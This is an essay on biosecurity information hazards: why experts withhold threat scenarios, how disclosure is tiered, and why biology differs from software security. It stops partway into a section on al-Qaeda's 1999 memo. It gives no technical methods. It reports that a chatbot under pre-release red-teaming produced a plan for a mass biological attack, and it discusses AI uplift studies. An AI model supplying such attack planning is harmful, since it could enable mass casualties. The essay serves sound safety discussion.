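# Biological threat scenarios that experts keep out of public discussion, and how to handle them

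## What is being withheld, and why information can be dangerous

Biosecurity specialists work to prevent the deliberate or careless spread of dangerous organisms and toxins. Much of that work rests on threat scenarios, which are accounts of who might cause a biological disaster, with what, and how. Specialists publish many of these and debate them openly. An undisclosed scenario is one that they know or suspect but choose not to describe in public. They may share it only with governments or trusted colleagues, or with nobody. Withholding scenarios matters most for global catastrophic biological risks, the risks of a biological event severe enough to damage civilisation worldwide. With these risks, publishing what an attacker could use or hiding what a defender needed could lead to a great many deaths.

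The public usually encounters this practice as missing details in a news story. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, told The New York Times that an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release, and that the chatbot had laid out a plan for a mass attack. According to La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish version of the Times report, he asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name and other details for fear of inspiring someone. He also declined to name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement. Readers learn that the episode shook him and that he thought the safeguards the company then added were insufficient, but they cannot check whether he was right.

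The same gap appears among AI leaders. In July 2026, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost every AI leader its writers asked in private for their worst fear named a killer pathogen, and that these leaders put the point more carefully in public. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish wrote on an effective altruism forum that people outside the field who want to know more are told to stay away from the topic, and told that the reasons may also be too dangerous to explain.

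### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The term excludes lies and errors, though these can also do harm. Calling a fact an information hazard gives a reason for caution, but does not show that the fact should be kept secret. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of knowledge far outweigh its harms.

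Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the dangerous information travels. Four of his types matter here.

A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific, detailed data. His examples are the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An everyday example is the combination to a neighbour's safe.

An idea hazard needs no such detail. The general idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb was valuable to any state with good physicists, who could work out the rest. Sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, one of the eleven unnamed biosecurity experts recalled that in the early 1940s the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was among the most closely guarded secrets. After Hiroshima, every government knew it.

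An attention hazard is harm from pointing people to a danger, even when the facts are already public. An attacker has to search among countless ways to hurt people, and a list of what worries experts most would shorten the search. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changed how he writes because of attention hazards. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), he described in general terms some dangerous material that anyone can find online, and told readers he had deliberately left out the citations. He argued that one link does almost no harm, but if every author adds one, the worst details become easy for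 anyone to find.

A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom mentions bad role models and the way a firm organises its work, which a rival might imitate without seeing a document. In biosecurity, a detailed account of how a past group of attackers recruited members and divided tasks could serve as a template even if it contained no biology.

These distinctions matter in practice because reducing one hazard can leave another unchanged or make it worse. An editor who deletes a genetic sequence from a paper deals with the data hazard, but the title may still give away the idea. If the deletion starts a public dispute, the attention hazard grows. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, warned that late attempts at secrecy publicise the information and show bad actors which approaches experts find most dangerous.

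Lewis and colleagues also argued that information is overtaking physical material as the main security concern in biology. For decades, oversight relied on funders reviewing proposals, safety committees examining laboratory protocols and customs officers inspecting shipments. But companies now make DNA to order from a sequence sent as text, so some work that once required a physical sample can be done from a file. Old information can become more dangerous as such tools improve, and nobody can take it back once it is public.

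Secrecy is complicated because dangerous biology is not a separate subject. Much of biology is to some extent "dual-use", meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Lewis and colleagues point out that even a discovery about how a common medicine works might help someone who wants to defeat it. The US government tries to pick out a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", which it defines as life-science work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, uses the term "information hazard of concern" for information that meets nearly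 the same test.

Such definitions still require judgement in borderline cases. The US policy in force when Lewis and colleagues wrote covered only work that both fell into one of seven categories of experiment and used an organism from an official list. They thought it easy to imagine hazardous work outside both, and concluded that no clear line separates biology that is safe to share from biology that should be withheld.

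### From a bare warning to a method

Information can't be cleanly divided into open and secret, so specialists decide how much to say. A specialist worried about a made-up disease, Quillon fever, could describe it at the five levels of detail in the table, where "feature F" is a placeholder that stands for nothing real. The scale is informal, and the right-hand column gives the general tendency for a scenario that is not yet public.

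| Level of detail | What the specialist says about Quillon fever | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| That a danger exists | "One disease we have studied could be far worse than COVID-19." | Public |
| Broad class | "It is a virus, and we fear a deliberate release." | Usually public |
| Properties | "People pass it on for days before they feel ill." | Disputed |
| Mechanism | "Feature F of the virus causes the silent spread." | Usually withheld |
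| Method | The materials and steps for obtaining or making it | Withheld |

Even the top row can include substantive information. Axios reported a survey in which 272 researchers estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Assuming that efforts to reduce the risks continue, they estimated a 12% chance for each of two sources: AI's dangerous capabilities, and AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. People can quote and dispute these figures without learning anything about a pathogen.

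Natural diseases are an exception to the table. Textbooks explain the properties and mechanism of influenza because doctors need to know them. If a scenario involves a known pathogen, the pathogen's name can therefore reveal more than a long description would, since the reader can look up the rest. Relman's request makes sense for this reason. The newspaper could report that a plan existed and how it had come about, but printing the name would have revealed several further levels at once.

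Specialists disagree about how much to say publicly. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours said that people in the field have to talk about threats to get funding for defence, but should not give recipes, step-by-step descriptions or very specific ideas. Another is cautious about discussing even some broad categories and ways of framing the problem. Esvelt goes furthest in principle, since he can imagine research ideas so hazardous that sharing them publicly in any form would be unwise, which rules out even the top row. Specialists can also change their minds about a particular case. They initially kept their worries about mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, private but later made them public.

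The audience matters as much as the content. A third expert would give national security professionals a detailed factual account, give the wider biosecurity community a more generic one, and perhaps not mention deliberate misuse to the general public at all. Tiered disclosure formalizes this approach into a procedure in which the specialist publishes a summary and gives fuller detail only to vetted people who need it. Similarly, the RAND working paper's example recommendation for a project with an intermediate risk score is to do the research and publish the results, but leave out the methodology and the sensitive datasets.

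The weakness of any such arrangement is that information leaks between levels. Crawford and colleagues illustrate this with an invented disease. A careful researcher publishes a warning about it but leaves out the methods. A second researcher, who also wants to prevent harm, reads the warning and writes a paper that fills them in. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each release something alone, so whoever misjudges the release most optimistically decides for all of them.

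However, the procedural details in the bottom row of the table may be less useful for misuse than they seem, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Lewis and colleagues think the need for this knowledge may be an important barrier to misuse, though they doubt that the barrier will last as science becomes more accessible. To the extent that it does last, a published method is not enough to give someone a working capability, and the case for hiding every procedural detail is weaker.

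### Silence for other reasons

Relman withheld the pathogen's name because he feared it might inspire an attack, and the chatbot's name because of a contract. At least three other motives for silence also have little to do with what an attacker might learn.

Classification law is the most rigid of them. American policy has leaned towards openness since a 1985 presidential directive said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Governments handle exceptions through security classification or export controls. An expert who works in government told 80,000 Hours that this can catch people off guard, because someone on a government contract who thinks of a new vulnerability has to classify it according to a guide, even if the idea occurred to them that morning. The expert's example was a way to kill a million people with a paperclip.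 A specialist in that position may be unable to discuss the idea even if they believe publishing it would do good.

Information is also withheld for diplomatic reasons, even when it might be useless to a terrorist. One expert said that states and officials often avoid accusing a country of running a biological weapons programme because they hope to work with that country later and do not want to accuse it of war crimes.

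Embarrassment is another reason for silence. Catastrophic scenarios sound outlandish to many listeners, and another of the 80,000 Hours experts warned that a specialist who raises them clumsily can lose credibility that is hard to win back. Bostrom calls this problem a signalling hazard, and observes that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots, leaving important research undone. Fear for one's reputation therefore involves an information hazard under his broad definition. But the immediate harm falls on the speaker, so grouping it with the risk of helping a mass murderer would be misleading.

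Outsiders can't easily tell these silences apart, so they should give less weight to a bare "I can't tell you". The speaker may be withholding a dangerous mechanism, something diplomatically awkward, or a half-formed idea they would rather not defend. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to deeper secrets raises a person's standing among insiders and is for many their main source of power, so it is no surprise if they think that publication endangers the nation. Bostrom accepts that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical. Specialists could remove some of the doubt with little risk by saying which reason applies to which omission, as Relman did, since it is rarely dangerous to admit being bound by a contract or a secrecy rule.

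### Why biology cannot simply copy computer security

Computer security researchers have dealt with dangerous knowledge for decades, and their custom is to disclose it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker, allows some time for a fix and then publishes. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, cites the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's rule, under which the agency may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, even if no fix exists. People who find biological secrecy excessive sometimes ask why biologists don't do the same.

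Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer the most systematic answer in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway or could not use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if publication brings more people to work on the problem, if a good solution is possible, and if that solution is easy to distribute.

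Software does well on these tests. Attackers can often find flaws by themselves, because new flaws appear constantly and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches most users automatically over the internet.

Biological threats are harder to fix than software flaws, mainly because a solution may not exist. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote, almost four decades after its discovery. Even when a vaccine exists, someone has to manufacture it, ship it and persuade people to take it. Millett adds that computer users can switch to another operating system, while people facing a biological threat have no equivalent option.

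The danger of sharing information also depends on how many possible attackers there are and how skilled they are. Lewis and colleagues note that only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, while one person could exploit a hole in a banking program. Biological threats vary widely in the money, equipment and experience they require. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, defenders may as well share easily discovered facts, since those attackers probably have them. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, some would never make even an easy discovery on their own, and publishing it would give it to them.

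The contrast between biology and computing is not absolute. Shevlane and Dafoe allow that the prospect of developing an effective treatment in reasonable time could weigh in favour of publication. Unpatchable flaws also occur outside biology. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Some biological safeguards are software, such as the programs that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Millett thinks a countdown to publication might suit an ordinary bug in such a program if its makers can fix it in time. He doubts that it suits a gap through which someone could obtain hazardous genetic material, because that gap may take far longer to close or may never be closed.

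The comparison matters more now that AI companies are borrowing from it. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) describes how Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release while roughly 50 partner organisations used it to look for software flaws. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 serious ones. In June 2026 a White House order set up a voluntary cybersecurity scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings consider 30 days useful for software but a poor guide for biology, where just assessing a model's risk may take weeks or months. They also insist that a delay is worthwhile only if people use it to strengthen defences, for instance by updating the screening of DNA orders. Likewise, if a specialist keeps a threat secret and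 nobody works on the problem in the meantime, the secrecy protects the public only until someone else discovers the threat.

Some defences can be developed with little knowledge of the undisclosed scenarios. A vaccine developer has to know a good deal about one particular disease, but broad-spectrum defences such as respirators, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks work against many pathogens. An engineer can improve a school's ventilation without hearing any undisclosed scenario, and can explain the work to anybody. But deciding how much to spend on ventilation and how much on vaccines depends partly on how likely those scenarios are and whether clean air would help in them. Secrecy also makes it harder for people within the profession to understand the risks. One expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours remembered entering biosecurity and struggling even to define the problem, because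 colleagues were unwilling to spell it out.

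## How biosecurity specialists decide what to leave unsaid

Specialists who fear leaking a dangerous idea still have to talk to students, funders and one another. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, two of them, Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian (2024), explain how they try to do so and advise people who lead or join discussion groups for newcomers to the field. Will Saunter adapted the May 2024 version for a pandemics course at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Bakerlee and Alexanian tell readers that Bakerlee makes grants in biosecurity, while Alexanian works in the field but does not make grants. They describe the document as unofficial and unfinished, and expect some experienced colleagues to disagree with parts of it.

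Biosecurity specialists use "info hazard" to mean true information that makes a global biological catastrophe more likely if it reaches the wrong hands. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which also covers harms as small as those from a leaked safe combination.

They argue for caution because discussing a specific threat will often do more harm than good. Like Shevlane and Dafoe, they think many biological threats would be hard to block even if everyone knew about them, and that broad-spectrum defences could be the best response whatever the details. They also doubt that anyone can reliably predict the effects of speaking up. The researchers who warned about nuclear weapons in the 1940s were clever and security-minded, but may still have sped up the arms race.

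### Six recommendations

Bakerlee and Alexanian's advice comes down to six points:

1. Avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology.
2. Base discussions of threats on well-known historical examples where possible.
3. Focus on broad-spectrum defences with few downsides.
4. Consult others before acting to reduce catastrophic biological risks.
5. Step in kindly if a discussion drifts towards information hazards.
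6. Use the available resources, and ask for help.

Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage brainstorming because a new idea may be what an attacker lacks. Crawford and colleagues likewise argue that states and terrorists may have trouble developing ideas, so a researcher who shares a clever one could give them something they would not have thought of. Bakerlee and Alexanian also worry about their own readers. Most people who work on pandemics do not concentrate on the very worst outcomes, so if discussion groups for newcomers do, these well-meaning groups could produce most of the new ideas for biological catastrophe.

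Biosecurity specialists advise consulting others to guard against the unilateralist's curse. They suggest checking with someone more senior even before publishing a blog post or running a hackathon on catastrophic risks. They ask people who write to them for help to leave the details of the hazard out of the message, and offer to arrange a more secure conversation if those details matter.

Biosecurity specialists suggest several responses when a conversation is already going wrong. A participant can interrupt to say they are uncomfortable, reframe the discussion around a historical case, or change the subject without saying why, to avoid drawing attention to the hazard. They can also say nothing at the time and speak to someone afterwards.

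A drawback of redirecting a conversation is that the other participants never learn they were steered away from anything. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, which the AI company wrote for its own staff and which Bakerlee and Alexanian list as further reading, limits this kind of concealment. Staff need not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should admit that they are following a policy of withholding information and explain why. A discussion leader could redirect a conversation and still follow that rule by answering honestly if anyone asks about the change of subject.

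### Where the guidance draws the line

Newcomers often can't tell which topics are dangerous, and asking can feel risky too. Bakerlee and Alexanian therefore list subjects they would not worry about, after checking the list with experienced colleagues. For some subjects, they also say where the safe part ends.

| Fairly safe to discuss | An information hazard |
|---|---|
| An imaginary virus, "SARS-CoV-X", that kills 99% of those infected and spreads as easily as measles | The biology that could give a virus those properties |
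| The fact that some companies making synthetic DNA do not screen orders adequately | A list of the companies that fail to screen |
| How much chatbots can tell users about classic biological weapons agents | How well chatbots can generate ideas for new biological weapons |

Specialists disagree about revealing the properties of an undisclosed scenario. If a specialist says that a real virus could acquire some frightening property, an attacker learns that the property is attainable. Because "SARS-CoV-X" is invented, with every bad property at its maximum, it doesn't reveal what a real virus could acquire. A class can still use it to ask whether hospitals would cope or how many respirators a city would need.

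Biosecurity specialists consider a topic safe to discuss if it is well known, which is a stricter test than whether it is public. Safe topics include the agents that state weapons programmes developed in the twentieth century and the fact that laboratories fairly often release dangerous organisms by accident. Obscure papers do not pass just because a determined reader could find them, since repeating such material would create an attention hazard by pointing more people to it.

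The entry on chatbots is the most likely to be out of date. Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote that the published tests of AI models they knew of in March 2024 seemed fairly responsible. Researchers had tested whether AI lowers the barriers to known kinds of misuse and had not looked for new kinds. The results could also lead directly to better safeguards, which a reading group's speculation rarely does.

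### Their answers to objections

Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage brainstorming attacks in order to prepare for them, even within a small group of trusted, careful people, because it is hard to judge who is trustworthy. They mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Carelessness is also a danger, and they link to a report on American soldiers who exposed nuclear weapons secrets through flashcard apps.

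Another objection is that silence is pointless because someone less responsible will eventually say the same thing. Specialists reply that "eventually" can be a long time. Charles Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did, even though the idea seemed so obvious in hindsight that Thomas Henry Huxley called himself extremely stupid for not having thought of it. Speaking first also would not stop the less responsible person from speaking later, and each repetition may increase the risk.

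Raising support for a defence is hard when nobody mentions the threat. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that it will sometimes be right to tell selected people, especially those who could develop countermeasures, but they don't think that decision should be made in a reading group.

They also try to keep people from worrying too much, and tell students whose project is about as risky as a typical thesis not to panic. They agree with the complaint that this caution is awful for clear thinking. It makes coordination harder, limits creative thinking and leaves newcomers struggling to understand what is going on. They expect even the best compromise between openness and secrecy to be frustrating.

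### What ten extra years would cost

Bakerlee and Alexanian use a numerical example, which they call contrived, to show why a delay of a few years could matter. In it, one new weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If everyone who knows about the design stays silent, someone rediscovers it in exactly ten years and it becomes widely known, so the world faces the threat for the last 20 years. If someone publishes it today, the world faces the threat for all 30. Assuming the danger is proportional to the time, the design's contribution rises by half, from 5% to 7.5% of the original total risk.

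They conclude that publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the total 30-year risk. This does not follow if the 5% is a share of the total risk, as their wording implies. If the total risk of a biological catastrophe over the period is 10%, for example, the design contributes 5% of that, or 0.5 percentage points, and publication raises its contribution to 0.75 points. The total risk then rises from 10% to 10.25%, which is a relative increase of 2.5% but only a quarter of a percentage point. Their figure would be right if the design by itself had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The corrected increase in this example is a tenth of theirs, but an extra 1-in-400 chance of a global catastrophe is still a serious harm.

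The example also leaves out any benefit from publication. The following extension is not Bakerlee and Alexanian's, but it keeps their figures. Let *d* be the danger in each year that the design is widely known, and suppose publication prompts people to build a defence that cuts this danger by a fraction *r*. If everyone stays silent and no defence appears, the total danger is 20*d*. If someone publishes, it is 30*d*(1 − *r*). Publication therefore pays when

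30(1 − *r*) < 20, or *r* > 10/30.

The defence has to remove more than a third of the yearly danger, assuming that it works immediately and that nobody could have built it later without the early publication.

The result changes if defenders could get the same reduction once someone rediscovers the design. Silence then leaves a danger of 20*d*(1 − *r*), compared with 30*d*(1 − *r*) for publication. Both are zero if the defence is perfect, and otherwise silence leaves less danger, so publication is never safer than silence. This holds even if the defence takes years to build, because publication gives attackers the design at the same time as defenders. Defenders get a head start only if they learn of the design first, which is the attraction of telling a few of them privately.

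The one-third threshold also depends on how long silence would last and on who already knows. The table varies those two assumptions and holds the others fixed, including the assumption that only early publication makes the defence available.

| Situation | Cut in yearly danger needed for publication to pay |
|---|---|
| Rediscovery in 3 years | More than 10% |
| Rediscovery in 10 years | More than 33% |
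| Rediscovery in 20 years | More than 67% |
| Rediscovery in 10 years, but some attackers already know, so the quiet years are half as dangerous as the later ones | More than 17% |

A specialist who expects others to take about 20 years to reach an idea independently, as Wallace did with Darwin's theory of natural selection, should require a very effective defence before publishing it. The defence can be much less effective if the specialist suspects that hostile states already have the idea.

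Publication could also reduce biological risks beyond the particular threat. In the example, it raises total catastrophic biological risk by 2.5%. If the resulting alarm persuaded governments to install clean air systems that cut this higher total by slightly less than 2.5%, total risk would return to its previous level. Bakerlee and Alexanian would object that governments can install clean air systems without hearing about the design, so the improvement is not a benefit of publishing it. The case for describing specific threats is weak if officials will pay for general defences after a general warning, but much stronger if they act only when someone shows them a specific danger.

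### What eleven experts told 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours asked specialists how they decide what to leave unsaid, and the eleven answers it published in October 2024 differ widely. It chose people it considered trustworthy and established in the field. They were all at least mid-career and included policymakers in national governments, grantmakers at foundations, and researchers in universities and companies. Some, but not all, identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

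The answers are useful for their reasoning, but they are poor evidence of how common each view is. The experts were not a random sample, and 80,000 Hours interviewed them almost a year before publication, so their answers predate a great deal of progress in AI. Anonymity let people criticise powerful colleagues, but it also prevents readers from checking whether a speaker has a stake in the matter. 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* acknowledges that Alexanian worked on both the interviews and the guidance, so the two are not fully independent.

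Three of the experts, whom 80,000 Hours identifies only by number, lean towards caution. Expert 11 would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who need it. Expert 1 thinks the field underestimates bad actors, and would not publicise the sequences of new potential pandemic pathogens. In 2004, an American National Academies report recommended making pathogen sequences public because the benefit to research outweighed the risk, but Expert 1 thinks this is no longer true now that DNA synthesis is more accessible. Expert 8 is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it, but also dislikes being unable to discuss important issues.

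Four experts lean towards openness. Expert 9 believes that fixing most vulnerabilities takes political action and money, and that governments can't fix problems nobody has told them about. Expert 3 rejects dividing information into safe and unsafe, because telling a small circle is very different from issuing a press release. Expert 3 also expects people to rediscover many dangerous ideas anyway, and would rather have engineers and social scientists working on solutions early. Experts 5 and 7 object to secrecy more strongly.

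For the remaining four experts, much depends on the audience and the speaker's goal. Expert 10 asks whether sharing is necessary to inspire action, whether the listener has the power to act, and whether the listener can be discreet. If any answer is no, this expert thinks hard and often consults colleagues before saying anything. Expert 6 varies the amount of detail with the audience. Expert 2, who works in government, can take sensitive information straight to policymakers and worries that academics have no similar route. Expert 4 shares information when it serves a goal, but does not set out to imagine everything that could go wrong.

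Lewis and colleagues recommend an approach similar to this last group's, advising specialists to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. For example, a specialist might share a fact with an engineer who can fix a vulnerability but not post it on a public forum.

Part of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured well. Expert 4 suggests that much of the worry about dual-use research is overblown if malicious people are rare or will not try very hard, but admits to having no good numbers. Expert 1 assumes that attackers are more capable than the field believes. Two people with the same values could reach opposite conclusions about publishing a paper because they disagree about how common, determined and capable attackers are.

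### Secrecy, influence and hidden mistakes

Expert 7 makes the most serious accusation in the interviews: a few people have used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of power over the field. Expert 7 likes most of them, but says they make too many mistakes to deserve that kind of trust in the areas where the expert knows enough to judge their reasoning. The expert would be surprised if they were much more reliable in the areas they keep secret, and therefore suspects that their threat scenarios contain severe errors that outsiders can't identify or challenge anyone about.

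The expert has also heard some of the secrets and is generally unimpressed by them, but keeps them to be cooperative and trustworthy. Such silence misleads outsiders, because a scenario that several insiders privately consider weak can keep its reputation when none of them will describe it in enough detail to criticise it.

Insiders could answer that Expert 7 has heard only the secrets that colleagues were willing to share. Those colleagues may have told nobody the most dangerous ones, so unimpressive examples are weak evidence about the rest. This is a fair reply on that point, but it doesn't address the argument about mistakes, which rests on work that Expert 7 could check. Insiders could also use the same reply to defend any secret, including a worthless one.

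Bakerlee and Alexanian offer a different defence. They say they could think through a fair amount of what to prioritise using historical weapons programmes and past research on making viruses more dangerous, and they would bet that priorities rarely depend on the mechanism of a speculative future threat. If they are right, errors in the secret scenarios do limited damage because few decisions depend on them. Expert 7, however, finds it very hard to decide what matters most without a detailed model of the problem, and thinks that people one or two levels lower down suffer more from not having one.

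The two accounts may be about different decisions. A student deciding whether to work on pandemics at all can learn enough from smallpox, the influenza of 1918 and the Soviet weapons programme. Choosing between expensive defences is harder. Suppose a government considers buying powered respirators for 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, at $500 each, for a total of $40 billion before storage and replacement. Outbreaks like those of the past might justify large stocks of ordinary masks, but the case for this purchase depends on how likely a far worse airborne disease is. If advisers say their estimate rests on scenarios they can't describe, the finance ministry has to trust them or refuse. Expert 3 has seen the second reaction, and reports that secrecy causes scepticism, resentment and some ridicule when people want cooperation.

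Secrecy also keeps out people who would like to help. Expert 3 has met many young researchers outside the effective altruism community who had worried about the misuse of their own work and were delighted to learn that someone was dealing with the problem. They hadn't known that the field existed, or hadn't known the right people to get in. Junior researchers who do get in can struggle to advance, because they can't show employers their best work if it is secret. Expert 7 finds the secrecy demoralising and says it produces stronger status hierarchies than in other fields concerned with doing good.

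A newcomer who discovers something dangerous may also have no obvious official to tell. The United States once planned to provide one. *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that under the original charter of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, institutions could consult the board about difficult dual-use experiments. Officials asked for its advice on only a handful of projects, always after the researchers had finished and were waiting to publish. The government removed the role from the charter in 2012, after a controversy over bird flu research.

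Bakerlee and Alexanian try to fill part of this gap by inviting readers to contact them. Their offer also illustrates Expert 7's concern about influence, since a young researcher who writes to Bakerlee may one day want a grant from him. They seem aware of the problem, because they let readers write to him anonymously or contact Alexanian instead.

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 is aimed mainly at institutions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends sharing fully specified threat scenarios only with trusted contacts, and mostly withholding the gravest even from them. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* adds forms and reviewers but leaves the final decision with an organisation's own leaders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment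 Research* (2026) comes closer to answering Expert 7. It proposes that a committee record its reasons for each restriction and set a date or condition for reconsidering it, and that other people be able to contest it. It warns that without such a procedure, an exception for information hazards could become a cover for "selective opacity".

### Realistic accounts and exotic ones

Expert 5 thinks the field worries about the wrong kind of talk. A story about someone building a weapon in a garage in two months and killing a billion people appeals to anyone who wants to do that. This expert says the attempt would actually take years, cost a great deal, meet constant obstacles and probably end in arrest. In this expert's view, people who tell the exciting version are advertising biological weapons, even if anyone they inspire fails, and an honest account of the difficulties would better deter a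 lone attacker.

Specialists often hint at horrors they refuse to describe. If Expert 5 is right, this caution may backfire, because it withholds the technical details but keeps the part most likely to inspire an attacker. Bakerlee and Alexanian's imaginary virus has a similar weakness if a speaker presents it as something an individual could make.

Realism also carries a risk, because a detailed explanation of why attackers fail gives the next attacker a list of problems to solve. Speakers can avoid this by describing the obstacles in general terms, as Expert 5 does when mentioning time, money and the police. The message also has to stay true. Expert 5, speaking around the end of 2023, based part of the reassurance on the decades of specialised training that virologists need. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study comparing what people can do with and without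 AI language models, reports that the models can enable people with limited biology training to perform at or above expert level. The tasks took place on computers, so the study does not show that novices could succeed in a laboratory, but it weakens any reassurance that rests on expertise alone.

Expert 5 objects to withholding mainly on practical grounds. Staff at DNA companies screen orders before a digital sequence is made into physical DNA, and they can ask the government for help. According to Expert 5, the government tells them about some of the sequences it considers dangerous but withholds others as information hazards. Someone could then order a withheld sequence from a company that doesn't know to refuse it.

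Officials may fear that a complete list would leak, and with some reason, since it would catalogue the sequences they consider most dangerous. But screeners have an unusually strong claim to the information because their job is to recognise those sequences. Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, find that American guidelines still leave much of the interpretation to individual companies, which leads to uneven screening and exploitable gaps. They propose a "safe harbor" network for companies to compare orders and customer information. This would help companies notice suspicious patterns and give officials better evidence about which sequences deserve concern, though it would not by itself give companies the information the government has not shared.

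### When attention itself is the danger

Expert 11 worries that raising awareness of biological threats in any tone, even a realistic one, could inspire more people to try to exploit them. This expert, who recalled the secrecy about whether an atomic bomb was possible, thinks biosecurity should recruit more experts but never become a mass movement.

Expert 9 argues that an adversary who could exploit advances in biotechnology can probably read the scientific literature, and so learns nothing from a statement that something is possible in theory. An adversary without those skills might learn something new but would struggle to use it. This argument leaves out the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could apply an idea but would not have thought of it themselves. Warnings are also more dangerous if AI enlarges this group by helping less skilled people act on what they read.

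*LLM Novice Uplift* acknowledges in its impact statement that it creates an attention hazard, because it tells readers that AI can replace some of the expertise an attacker used to need. It argues that hiding the result would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back the development of access controls, training and other safeguards. Expert 11 could accept the need to inform officials and AI companies and still ask why everyone else had to know. A private warning would have reached those who could act soonest, but it would not have let independent scientists check the result or let the public press for action if the companies did nothing.

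Expert 9 would speak about threats in a measured way that points towards solutions, without raising alarm for its own sake. They also treat a conversation with policymakers as very different from a newspaper opinion piece. Experts 9 and 11 therefore disagree less than it first seems, since both would often start with the same officials. They differ on what to do when those officials don't respond. Expert 9's approach allows for public pressure. Expert 11 would have to weigh the value of that pressure against the chance that a warning reaches someone who had never considered biology as a weapon. As evidence that this can happen, Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 message in which al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the enemy's repeated expressions of concern had drawn the group's attention to biological weapons.

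## Do public warnings give attackers ideas? The al-Qaeda memo and other historical evidence

Zawahiri's 1999 memo is the best-known evidence that public warnings can give attackers ideas. Bakerlee and Alexanian give it as their first example of how information can do harm. Lewis and colleagues state as fact that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. If they are right, the memo is a rare record of an attention hazard doing harm. But the claim rests on one sentence in one document, and the history of the programme supports only part of it.

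### What Zawahiri wrote

Alan Cullison, a reporter for The Wall Street Journal, found the message by luck. He was looking for a replacement computer in Kabul in late 2001 and paid $1,100 for two machines. Someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell, according to his account, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004). One of them, a desktop, held nearly a thousand text documents, and its main user had been Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. US officials confirmed to the Journal that the files were genuine, according to the Associated Press' *Kabul computer revealed files by top al-Qaida officials* (2001).

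People usually cite the memo from Cullison's September 2004 article in The Atlantic, but the Journal had already printed the key sentence on 31 December 2001. The Atlantic's version is more useful because it is longer, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce much of it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009).

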